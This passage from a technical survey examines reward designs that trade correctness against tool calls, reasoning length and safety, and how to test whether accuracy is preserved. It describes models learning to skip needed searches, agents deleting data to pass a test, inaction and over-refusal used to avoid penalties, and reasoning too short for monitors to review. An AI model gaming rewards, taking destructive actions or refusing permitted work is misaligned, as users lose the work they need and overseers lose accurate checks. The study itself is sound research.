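The product can still teach a model to skip a call it needs. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 80% of the time with three searches and 50% of the time from memory. Until an attempt with fewer searches succeeds, n is 3 and a correct answer with three searches earns 1. One correct answer from memory lowers n to 0, and it never rises again. A correct answer with three searches then earns only 0.59, so searching earns 0.8 × 0.59 = 0.47 on average, while answering from memory earns 0.50. Training therefore favours answering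 from memory, and accuracy falls by 30 points. Wang and colleagues assume that the best policy is always right when they argue that their reward preserves accuracy, but this model has no policy that is always right.

They compared two versions of the method with Search-R1, which trains on correctness alone. The table gives accuracy and mean calls for a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Benchmark | Search-R1 | *OTC* with PPO | *OTC* with GRPO |
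|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 44.9%, 3.28 | 44.6%, 1.04 | 44.4%, 0.99 |
| HotpotQA | 38.0%, 3.74 | 38.3%, 1.46 | 36.6%, 1.01 |
| 2Wiki | 32.6%, 4.12 | 36.3%, 1.87 | 31.1%, 0.94 |
| Bamboogle | 37.5%, 3.64 | 39.1%, 1.83 | 25.0%, 0.78 |

The PPO version removed more than half of the calls without losing accuracy. The GRPO version removed even more but lost accuracy on Bamboogle, whose questions require combining several facts, although the loss was only 8 of 64 questions. In a preliminary test with a code interpreter on the 2024 AIME, a 1.5B model's calls fell from 2.0 to 0.6 per problem, and its accuracy fell from 26.7% to 20.0%, a difference of two problems.

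The later version of the paper, *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*, highlights "tool productivity", the number of correct answers divided by the number of calls. This measure can rise even when the model skips calls it needs. On Bamboogle, the GRPO version of the method raises it from 0.10 to 0.32 but produces a third fewer correct answers.

### Protecting the calls a task needs

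Ye and colleagues object that n depends on the model's own attempts and so moves as training proceeds. They fix a budget for each task beforehand, by having a judge model reduce a known successful attempt to its essential steps. A correct answer earns

1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ(1 − u)),

where γ sets the price of a call and tanh lies between −1 and 1. The cost u is the number of calls divided by the budget, plus the share of the required evidence that the attempt never found. Repeated calls count twice. A failed attempt earns partial credit for the evidence it found, but always less than 0.5, which is the least a correct answer can earn.

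Penalizing missing evidence makes guessing less attractive. With γ at 1, a correct guess without any calls has u = 1 and earns 1. An attempt that finds all the evidence earns 1.23 if it uses half the budget, 1 if it uses all of it and 0.62 if it uses twice the budget. A lucky guess therefore no longer earns more than a search that stays under budget, though it still earns more than one that goes over.

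On GAIA, the 27B model improved from 51.3% to 57.4% while its calls fell from 10.7 to 5.2 per task. The 9B model stayed at about 40% while its calls fell from 8.3 to 3.4. More than half of the 9B model's reduction came from attempts that had previously run to the 20-call limit, nearly all of which had failed. The judge model classified 21% of the calls that training removed as necessary. The 9B model lost accuracy on all four sets of simpler questions, where there were fewer unnecessary calls to cut. On 2Wiki, it fell from 75.8% to 63.2%.

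Ye and colleagues also reimplemented *OTC*. Their 27B version almost stopped calling tools after step 300, averaging 0.01 calls per attempt. When no attempt in a group calls a tool, GRPO has no successful search to reinforce. The 4B version did not collapse in training, but on HotpotQA its calls fell from 2.89 to 0.77 and its accuracy from 45.2% to 30.6%.

Other methods protect necessary calls more directly. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) penalizes only calls above a budget, which it bases on a reference solution, and uses a separate reward to discourage missing calls. *ToolVision* (2026) allows six calls without penalty and subtracts 0.05 for each further one. It also gives a bonus of up to 0.5 for a correct answer that used a tool, but only on questions where the model had done better with tools than without. *ToolCUA* (2026) labels each task by whether tools help, and *MATCH* (2026) gives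 a fixed negative reward when a required call is missing.

All four require knowing before training which tasks need a tool. Developers can't simply leave that judgement to the model, because Wu (2026) finds in *To Call or Not to Call* that models often misjudge when they need a tool.

### When safety should outrank correctness

Suppose an agent is asked to fix a company's website. It could succeed by deleting the customer database that was causing the error, or fail and leave everything intact. A test that only loads the website would accept the first outcome, but the company would much prefer the second. For a rule like "do not delete data", the reward therefore has to reverse the order of priorities and rank a safe failure above an unsafe success.

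The table compares four rewards, where c is 1 for a correct outcome and s is 1 for a safe one. The numbers in brackets are the reward minus the mean reward of a group with one response of each kind.

| Outcome | Additive: c + 0.5s | Correctness-gated: c(1 + 0.5s) | Product: c × s | Safety-gated: c if safe, −1 if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, safe | 1.5 (+0.75) | 1.5 (+0.88) | 1 (+0.75) | 1 (+1.25) |
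| Correct, unsafe | 1 (+0.25) | 1 (+0.38) | 0 (−0.25) | −1 (−0.75) |
| Incorrect, safe | 0.5 (−0.25) | 0 (−0.63) | 0 (−0.25) | 0 (+0.25) |
| Incorrect, unsafe | 0 (−0.75) | 0 (−0.63) | 0 (−0.25) | −1 (−0.75) |

The first two rewards make deleting the database more likely. The correctness gate protects accuracy when the second signal is length, but here it is worse than the sum because it treats safe and unsafe failures alike. The product discourages the deletion, but no more than it discourages a safe failure. Only the safety gate gives a safe failure a higher reward than the deletion, although the sum would do the same with a safety weight above 1.

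As with correctness, a reward that ranks single responses correctly can still rank policies incorrectly. Under the safety gate, an agent that succeeds safely 90% of the time, fails safely 5% of the time and breaks the rule 5% of the time has an average reward of 0.85. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and never breaks the rule has an average reward of 0.80, so training favors the first agent. The penalty for a violation would have to exceed 2 for training to favor the second.

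A larger penalty makes inaction more attractive. If an agent's attempts succeed safely 10% of the time and break the rule 20% of the time, their average reward under the safety gate is −0.10, while doing nothing gets 0. A chat model can avoid the penalty by refusing to answer, so developers have to measure unnecessary refusals as well as unsafe answers.

Some safety costs don't conflict with correctness. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) trains image-and-text models to avoid errors that people would find hard to check. It gives all correct responses the same reward and penalizes only wrong ones, raising the penalty whenever the average risk exceeds a budget. Correct answers can still rank above wrong ones because only wrong answers cause the harm.

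### Three designs for chat models

The first applications of these ideas to language models dealt with harmful requests and used helpfulness in place of correctness. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings, with positive costs for harmful responses. They then maximised the average reward, using a learned multiplier to keep the average cost below a limit. Human evaluators found their 7B model more helpful and less harmful after three rounds of training.

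Dai and colleagues initially wanted every response to have a cost of at most 0, but settled for limiting the average cost because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee the stricter condition. With an average limit of 0, nine responses that each cost −1 can offset one that costs 8. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods that tighten the average limit, for example by requiring high confidence that the model meets it or by constraining the whole distribution of costs.

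In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) broke OpenAI's example policy into yes-or-no statements such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the method adds a weighted sum of these probabilities to the usual helpfulness reward. They fitted the weights on example responses so that an ideal refusal ranks above a clumsy one, which ranks above a harmful answer. This is an additive reward with weights large enough to put safety first, at least on responses like the examples.

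Human evaluators compared it with training on helpfulness alone and with training on human safety labels:

| Training | No disallowed content | No unnecessary refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Training on human labels produced the safest model, but it refused about 15% of acceptable requests. Training with the rules produced a less safe model that avoided most of those refusals. Scores on four general benchmarks stayed about the same. A developer who puts safety strictly first would still choose the human labels.

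*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., August 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. The reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety, each scored from 0 to 1. A response with a severe violation gets a safety score of 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is.

Simply multiplying helpfulness by safety would give an unhelpful refusal zero, the same as a severe violation. The method therefore also counts indirect help, such as explaining a risk or suggesting a safe alternative. A refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.4 then earns 0.4, more than a severe violation. But a borderline violation that is fully helpful and has a safety score of 0.5 still earns more than that refusal, at 0.5.

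In an experiment that changed only the safety training, the new method was safer than refusal training on requests that could have either harmless or harmful uses. It roughly matched refusal training on the rest, though it did slightly worse on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Human reviewers rated 90% of its responses safe, against 87% for refusal training, and found its response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

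The released models differed more. Of GPT-5's unsafe responses to prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for the older o3. But these models also differ in architecture, data and general ability, so the safety reward may explain only part of the gap.

### Penalties for an agent's actions

An agent can break a rule on the way to an acceptable result, so scoring the safety of its final answer is not enough. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) adds a program that checks every action against fixed rules, such as "read a file before overwriting it". The program penalises the tokens of an action that breaks a rule and credits the tokens of an action that fulfils a requirement. Training normalises these signals separately from the outcome reward, then combines the two.

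Penalizing only the forbidden command, rather than the whole attempt, lets training discourage it without discouraging the useful work around it. But the command's total advantage must still be negative. If success gives every token an advantage of +1 and the penalty adds −0.5 to the command's tokens, their total is +0.5, and the update makes the command more likely.

Li and Shi trained a 4B model on TerminalBench, where agents complete tasks by typing real commands. Over five runs, the penalty cut violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. Productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13 per episode, so the agent did not become passive. Success was 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. With so few successes, this experiment can't show whether the penalty would lower a capable agent's success rate. On simpler tasks in system administration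 and customer service, agents trained with the full method, which also used scripted examples of good behaviour, kept high success rates and nearly stopped breaking rules.

When Li and Shi trained a 30B model to write proofs and only penalised invalid steps, success fell to almost zero in all three runs, because a model that attempts nothing makes no errors. Adding a credit for progress fixed this in only one of three runs. On airline customer-service tasks, general rules such as "confirm before calling" also led to inaction, since the agent could obey them by never making risky tool calls.

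Even a successful penalty doesn't guarantee that an agent will never take a forbidden action. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robots, points out that limits on expected cost cannot certify that an individual action is safe, so it considers protection during use necessary. One such protection, shielding, blocks or corrects unsafe actions before the agent carries them out, but its guarantee depends on an accurate model of the environment.

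### Learned scores and checkable rules

The cost model in *Safe RLHF* and the scores in safe-completions are learned judgements, while the checks in *RLVP* are ordinary code. Rule-based rewards fall in between, because people write the rules but a language model grades responses against them. Mu and colleagues found that grading accuracy rose from 44% with their smallest grader to 94% with their largest, and that weak graders mainly caused unnecessary refusals.

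Even an accurate grader can mislead training if violations are rare. Suppose 1% of responses are unsafe, and the grader catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of safe responses. Then only about 16% of flagged responses are unsafe. A safety gate would mostly penalize safe responses, including some with correct answers.

On a customer-service task, Li and Shi compared a coded rule with a judge that was the same model as the agent. The judge caught every violation, and 94% of its flags were correct. Agents trained with the rule averaged 0.38 violations per episode and a 33% success rate, while those trained with the judge averaged 0.94 violations and never succeeded. The 33% is a mean over three runs with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points, which is what one complete success and two complete failures would give, although Li and Shi call the rule decisive in every run. The comparison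 favours the rule but is too small to show how reliable the rule is.

A judge that is good at finding failures can also make a poor reward. On the airline tasks, the model's criticism of its own work predicted failures much better than coded rules did, with an F1 score of 0.63 against 0.23. But when Li and Shi trained on that criticism, the task reward fell to zero. It rose from 0.10 to 0.35 when they trained with the coded rules, and from 0.09 to 0.50 when they used the outcome reward alone.

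Coded rules have a different weakness because they cover only what someone thought to write down. A rule against one deletion command does not stop an agent from emptying the same files with a different command. No simple rule can determine which of several permitted flight changes a customer wants. Developers can use code for actions they can define exactly and learned scores for the rest, but they should test the learned scores for false alarms as well as missed violations.

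### Whether brevity makes reasoning harder to review

People or weaker models sometimes read a model's written reasoning to look for mistakes or unsafe plans. A length penalty could make this easier by removing repetition, or harder by removing steps the reader needs. We know of no direct measurement of this effect from 2025 or 2026, though one may exist.

Two methods for measuring the readability of reasoning suggest why shortening it could help or hurt. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) counts shorter and less repetitive reasoning as more legible, and cites evidence that verbosity hampers weaker models overseeing stronger ones. It also tests whether a weaker model can continue the reasoning from a partial trace. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separately scores legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage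 (whether the text contains every step needed to reach the answer).

A length penalty could raise the first score and lower the second. Tzannetos and colleagues' model left only one line of reasoning, "100*.7=70", which is easy to follow, but the reader has to work out where the 0.7 came from. To measure the effect, a developer could train the same model with and without a length penalty and compare both scores on problems that both versions solve.

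Penalizing tool calls can also remove evidence. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the question was whether Giuseppe Verdi and Ambroise Thomas were both opera composers. Search-R1 made three searches, and the PPO version of *OTC* made one. The GRPO version answered correctly without searching, which left a reviewer with no search results to check.

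## Testing whether accuracy was preserved

In many of the experiments described so far, the trained model reportedly needed fewer resources to run and kept its accuracy. To support that claim, a developer has to name the model used for comparison and state the smallest loss of accuracy the test could have detected.

### Three baselines

Comparing the trained model with the starting model is easiest, but it measures the effect of the whole training run, including any gains from the correctness reward. To isolate the effect of the secondary cost, the developer needs a control run with the same training but the cost's coefficient set to zero.

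He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, trained Qwen3 models on mathematics with and without length rewards. DAST sets a length budget by difficulty, and ALP is the solve-rate penalty of Xiang and colleagues. The table gives averages over four benchmarks for the 8B model:

| Training | Accuracy | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 11,200 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 58.6% | 8,371 |
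| DAST | 57.0% | 9,350 |
| ALP | 58.8% | 8,292 |

DAST is 4.1 points more accurate than the starting model but 1.6 points less accurate than the control, which is plain GRPO trained only on correctness. DAST's responses are also longer than the control's, because training on correctness alone shortened responses by a quarter, probably as a result of its 6,144-token limit. Comparing DAST only with the starting model would hide the fact that plain GRPO does better on both accuracy and length.

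Whether accuracy appears to have been preserved can also depend on the baseline. *LACONIC* scored slightly below its starting model but above its control, because the control had itself been trained under a tight limit. The penalised run and its control should differ only in the penalty. In a comparison by Chambon and colleagues, a gain in correctness became a loss once both runs used the same tests.

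Runs with the same number of training steps can still use different amounts of compute, because shorter responses take less. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, therefore also compared their runs at an equal 576 GPU-hours. Models with strong length penalties still underperformed, although they had trained for more steps.

The third baseline gives both models the same number of tokens at test time. A tight cap favours the penalised model because it cuts off long reasoning before the answer. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, found that a 1,024-token cap lowered reasoning models' accuracy on basic arithmetic from 72% to 44%. The 16,384-token limit in He and colleagues' experiments may have had a similar but milder effect, since the untrained 8B model averaged 13,177 tokens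 on the 2025 AIME.

A developer can also compare models at equal average length. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this for a model trained with a linear length penalty and an adjustable effort setting. On software tasks, the trained checkpoints outperform the starting checkpoint at similar lengths. Training therefore improved the trade-off between accuracy and length, but determining whether the penalty reduced accuracy would require a comparison with a run trained without it.

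Suppose a model scores 50% before training, 58% after correctness-only training and 55% after training with a penalty, all with a generous token limit. With a 4,000-token cap, the scores are 30%, 40% and 54%. Under the generous limit, the penalised model is 5 points better than the starting model but 3 points worse than the correctness-only model, which it beats by 14 points under the cap. For a developer who puts correctness first, the 3-point loss is the relevant result.

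### Noise on small benchmarks

If a model is 35% accurate and answers 30 AIME problems once each, the standard error of its score is √(0.35 × 0.65/30) = 0.087, or 8.7 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such models' scores is √2 times as large, or 12.3 points, so the difference must be at least about 24 points to be significant at the 5% level.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) ran nine models 20 times each and found that a model's score on the 2024 AIME could vary by up to 15 points between runs. The gains several papers had reported from reinforcement learning on 1.5B models fell within this range. The paper recommends averaging scores over at least ten runs.

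*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which arises because a model gives different answers to the same question, from data noise, which arises because a test contains only some of the possible questions. Repeated sampling reduces only prediction noise. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) repeatedly evaluated one checkpoint on the AIME, with 32 answers per problem, and found a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.2 points across evaluations. That figure excludes data noise because every evaluation used the same 30 problems.

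A paired comparison reduces data noise by taking the difference between the two models on each problem, which cancels the difficulty common to both. For example, suppose the models solve half of the 30 problems about 10% of the time and the other half about 60% of the time, and the effect of the penalty varies between problems with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
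|---|---|---|
| One answer per problem, unpaired | 12.3 points | 24 points |
| One answer per problem, paired | 10.6 points | 21 points |
| 64 answers per problem, unpaired | 6.6 points | 13 points |
| 64 answers per problem, paired | 2.2 points | 4.4 points |

A test can detect smaller differences in accuracy if it uses both pairing and repeated sampling. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, either method alone lowers the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to 8, and both together lower it to between 2 and 4.

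Neither method accounts for differences between training runs. *Projected Distillation* (2026) points out that an error bar from repeated evaluations of one checkpoint does not show where another training run would end. Two of Lee and colleagues' runs with the same length reward finished at 84.4% and 59.6% on MATH500. Developers should also count failed runs. One of Nohara and colleagues' penalised runs became unstable, so they restarted it and reported the second attempt. They disclose this, but if a penalty makes such failures more likely, leaving them out makes the penalty look better than it is.

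More samples also can't correct for problems the model has already seen. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) notes that some models can complete half of the 2024 AIME problem statements from memory. A model that remembers an answer may need little reasoning to produce it, so shortening its reasoning could look safer than it would be on unfamiliar problems.

### A non-inferiority test

A test that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. In *SemanticFold* (2026), a study of compressing the sequence a model processes internally, accuracy fell from 41.0% to 35.7% under one setting. The confidence interval for the change ran from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 4.3, so the result is consistent with no change but also with losses that few developers would accept.

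A non-inferiority test instead asks whether the data rule out a loss larger than some margin:

1. Before seeing any results, choose the margin m, the largest acceptable loss.
2. Test the penalised model and the control on the same problems, and calculate the mean difference d (penalised minus control) and its standard error.
3. Calculate the lower bound, d − 1.645 × standard error.
4. Claim that accuracy was preserved within the margin only if the lower bound is above −m.

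If the margin is 2 points and the observed loss is 0.5, a standard error of 0.8 puts the lower bound on the change in accuracy at −1.8, and the model passes. With the standard error of 2.2 from the 30-problem example, the bound is −4.1 and the model fails.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of problems needed:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842)/m)² × v,

where v is the variance of the difference between the models on a single problem. If the true difference is zero, a test of this size has an 80% chance of passing. (Singh uses the formula for a two-sided equivalence test, which would pass only about 60% of the time.) In the earlier example, a 2-point margin requires about 5,300 problems with one answer each, or about 235 with 64 answers each. A 1-point margin requires four times as many.

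Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original, and none had stated a margin in advance. Without one, a developer who sees a loss of 1.8 points can decide afterwards that 3 points is acceptable. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) acknowledges choosing its 3-point margin after seeing the data. *Closing the Social-Semantic Gap* (2026), which shortens users' prompts, fixed its margin beforehand at 1 point on a 15-point quality scale. Its test statistics imply a loss of about 0.35 points, with an upper bound of about 0.8, which is within the margin.

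A developer who accepts no loss would need a margin of zero, and a model would then pass only if it were measurably better than the control. To test a training method instead of one checkpoint, the developer also has to repeat both kinds of training several times and include the variation between runs in the standard error.

### Hard problems

Average accuracy can stay within the margin while accuracy on hard problems falls. If accuracy rises by half a point on each of 450 problems and falls by 10 points on each of the 50 hardest, the average falls by only 0.55 points.

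Nohara and colleagues trained three small models with length penalties of different strengths and sampled 64 answers to each AIME problem. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the best penalised run scored 24.7% on the 2024 AIME with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the run without a penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000. On the harder 2025 AIME, accuracy in the same runs rose with response length, from 13.3% to 21.5%. Averaging the two contests would hide the fact that shortening responses helped on one and hurt on the other.

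He et al. found that length matters most on problems that a model solves between 25% and 75% of the time. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B with a penalty on every response, many problems in the 25–50% group improved, while the easiest group declined slightly. Part of this pattern could be due to chance if He et al. used the same answers to group the problems and to calculate the "before" scores. Problems on which the model was unlucky would then land in a harder group and seem to improve after training. Grouping the problems with a separate set of answers avoids this.

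### Unfamiliar domains

Several studies train on mathematics and then test on other tasks or harder mathematics. The table includes LC-R1, which Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) use in *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models* to remove checking after the first correct answer. *TRiMS* (2026) rewards the shortest sufficient reasoning, and *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) tests an ordinary penalty on all responses as a baseline.

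| Model and training | Test | Accuracy | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, LC-R1 | GPQA Diamond (science) | 46.6% → 47.2% | 6,508 → 4,604 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, LC-R1 | GPQA Diamond (science) | 34.5% → 33.6% | 8,516 → 4,489 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, *TRiMS* | MMLU (general knowledge) | 38.1% → 48.2% | 1,719 → 388 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, penalty on all responses | GSM-Hard (arithmetic with large numbers) | 15.3% → 8.1% | 97 → 40 |

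Models trained for brevity also give shorter answers on new subjects, but the effect on accuracy varies. The 7B model trained with LC-R1 kept its science score while losing 3.5 points on GSM8K's grade-school problems, so accuracy can fall more in the familiar domain than in a new one. The Llama model lost about a third of its accuracy on GSM8K and nearly half on GSM-Hard. All four rows use the starting model as the baseline, so none separates the effect of the penalty from that of the rest of the training. Mathematics training is unlikely to have taught the *TRiMS* model much general knowledge, and its 10-point gain may mean that the original model often failed to finish or present its answers properly.

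### Success in several attempts

Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves every problem half the time and one that always solves half the problems both have a pass@1 of 50%, but their pass@8 scores are 99.6% and 50%. The difference matters if a verifier can pick out the correct attempt. It also matters for further training, which can only reinforce solutions the model sometimes finds.

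A length penalty could lower pass@k by removing rare but useful lines of reasoning. *Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a 7B model with 16 answers per problem. The penalty lowered pass@16 on the 2024 AIME from 80% to 76.7%. The paper concludes that the penalty consistently degrades pass@k, but the AIME drop is one problem in 30, and on the other five benchmarks pass@16 fell by 0.2 points on two and did not change on three.

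Pass@k is also noisier than pass@1. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) evaluated one checkpoint 16 times on the 2024 AIME and found standard deviations of 2.0 points for pass@1 and 5.5 for pass@8. Pass@k comparisons also need a control model trained only on correctness, because that training itself changes which problems a model can solve. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), it lowered the number of 2024 AIME problems that a Qwen model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 27 to 25, but raised the number for the 2025 AIME from 23 to 25.

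Systems without a verifier often take the most common of several answers. Nohara and colleagues found that as responses grew longer, individual answers became more scattered, but the majority answer kept becoming more accurate, even where pass@1 had stopped improving or begun to fall. Developers who use majority voting should therefore test the majority answer, since the best length for a single attempt may be too short for voting.

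### What to log during training

A final test can show that accuracy fell, but finding the cause requires records from training.

| Quantity | Warning sign | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and cost, separately | Reward rises while accuracy falls | The coefficient is too high |
| Share of correct responses with a negative advantage | The share grows in groups that include wrong answers | The penalty puts correct responses below the group mean |
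| Share of groups in which only cost varies | Many such groups are all correct | Normalisation magnifies small differences in cost |
| Share of groups in which only cost varies | Many such groups are all wrong | Training rewards cheap failures |
| Multiplier | It stays at its ceiling | The model cannot meet the limit at the highest permitted price |
| Multiplier | It swings up and down | The multiplier reacts too late |

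The total reward can rise even as accuracy collapses. In *Selective Latent Thinking*, with a penalty of 0.005 per token, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 53.9% to 35.6% while responses shrank from 78 tokens to 29, so the average reward rose from about 0.15 to 0.21. The decline in accuracy can also start late in training. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) reports that AIME accuracy held steady or rose slightly at first, then collapsed in every run that continued too long. A developer who regularly tests the model on separate problems, with a generous token limit, can detect the decline and return to an earlier checkpoint.

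Response length is more informative when the log separates correct responses from wrong ones. When a penalty applied to every response, the 4B model trained by He and colleagues first wrote shorter responses and then longer ones, mainly because its wrong responses grew longer. The average length should also include every sampled response. In one experiment by Nohara and colleagues, the log included only the shorter half of each group, so the method appeared to save tokens early in training when it did not.

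Ling and colleagues suggest that heavy penalties make some correct responses less likely, and that accuracy collapses once answers become shorter than the model needs. Measuring the share of correct responses with a negative advantage would test this explanation and Vollmer's similar account of the Metis specialist. The measurement should separate groups with both correct and incorrect responses from all-correct groups, where GRPO gives some correct responses a negative advantage whenever their costs differ.

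The same split helps to interpret the multiplier. If the multiplier keeps rising but responses do not get shorter, and most groups are all correct, dividing by the standard deviation is probably cancelling the multiplier.
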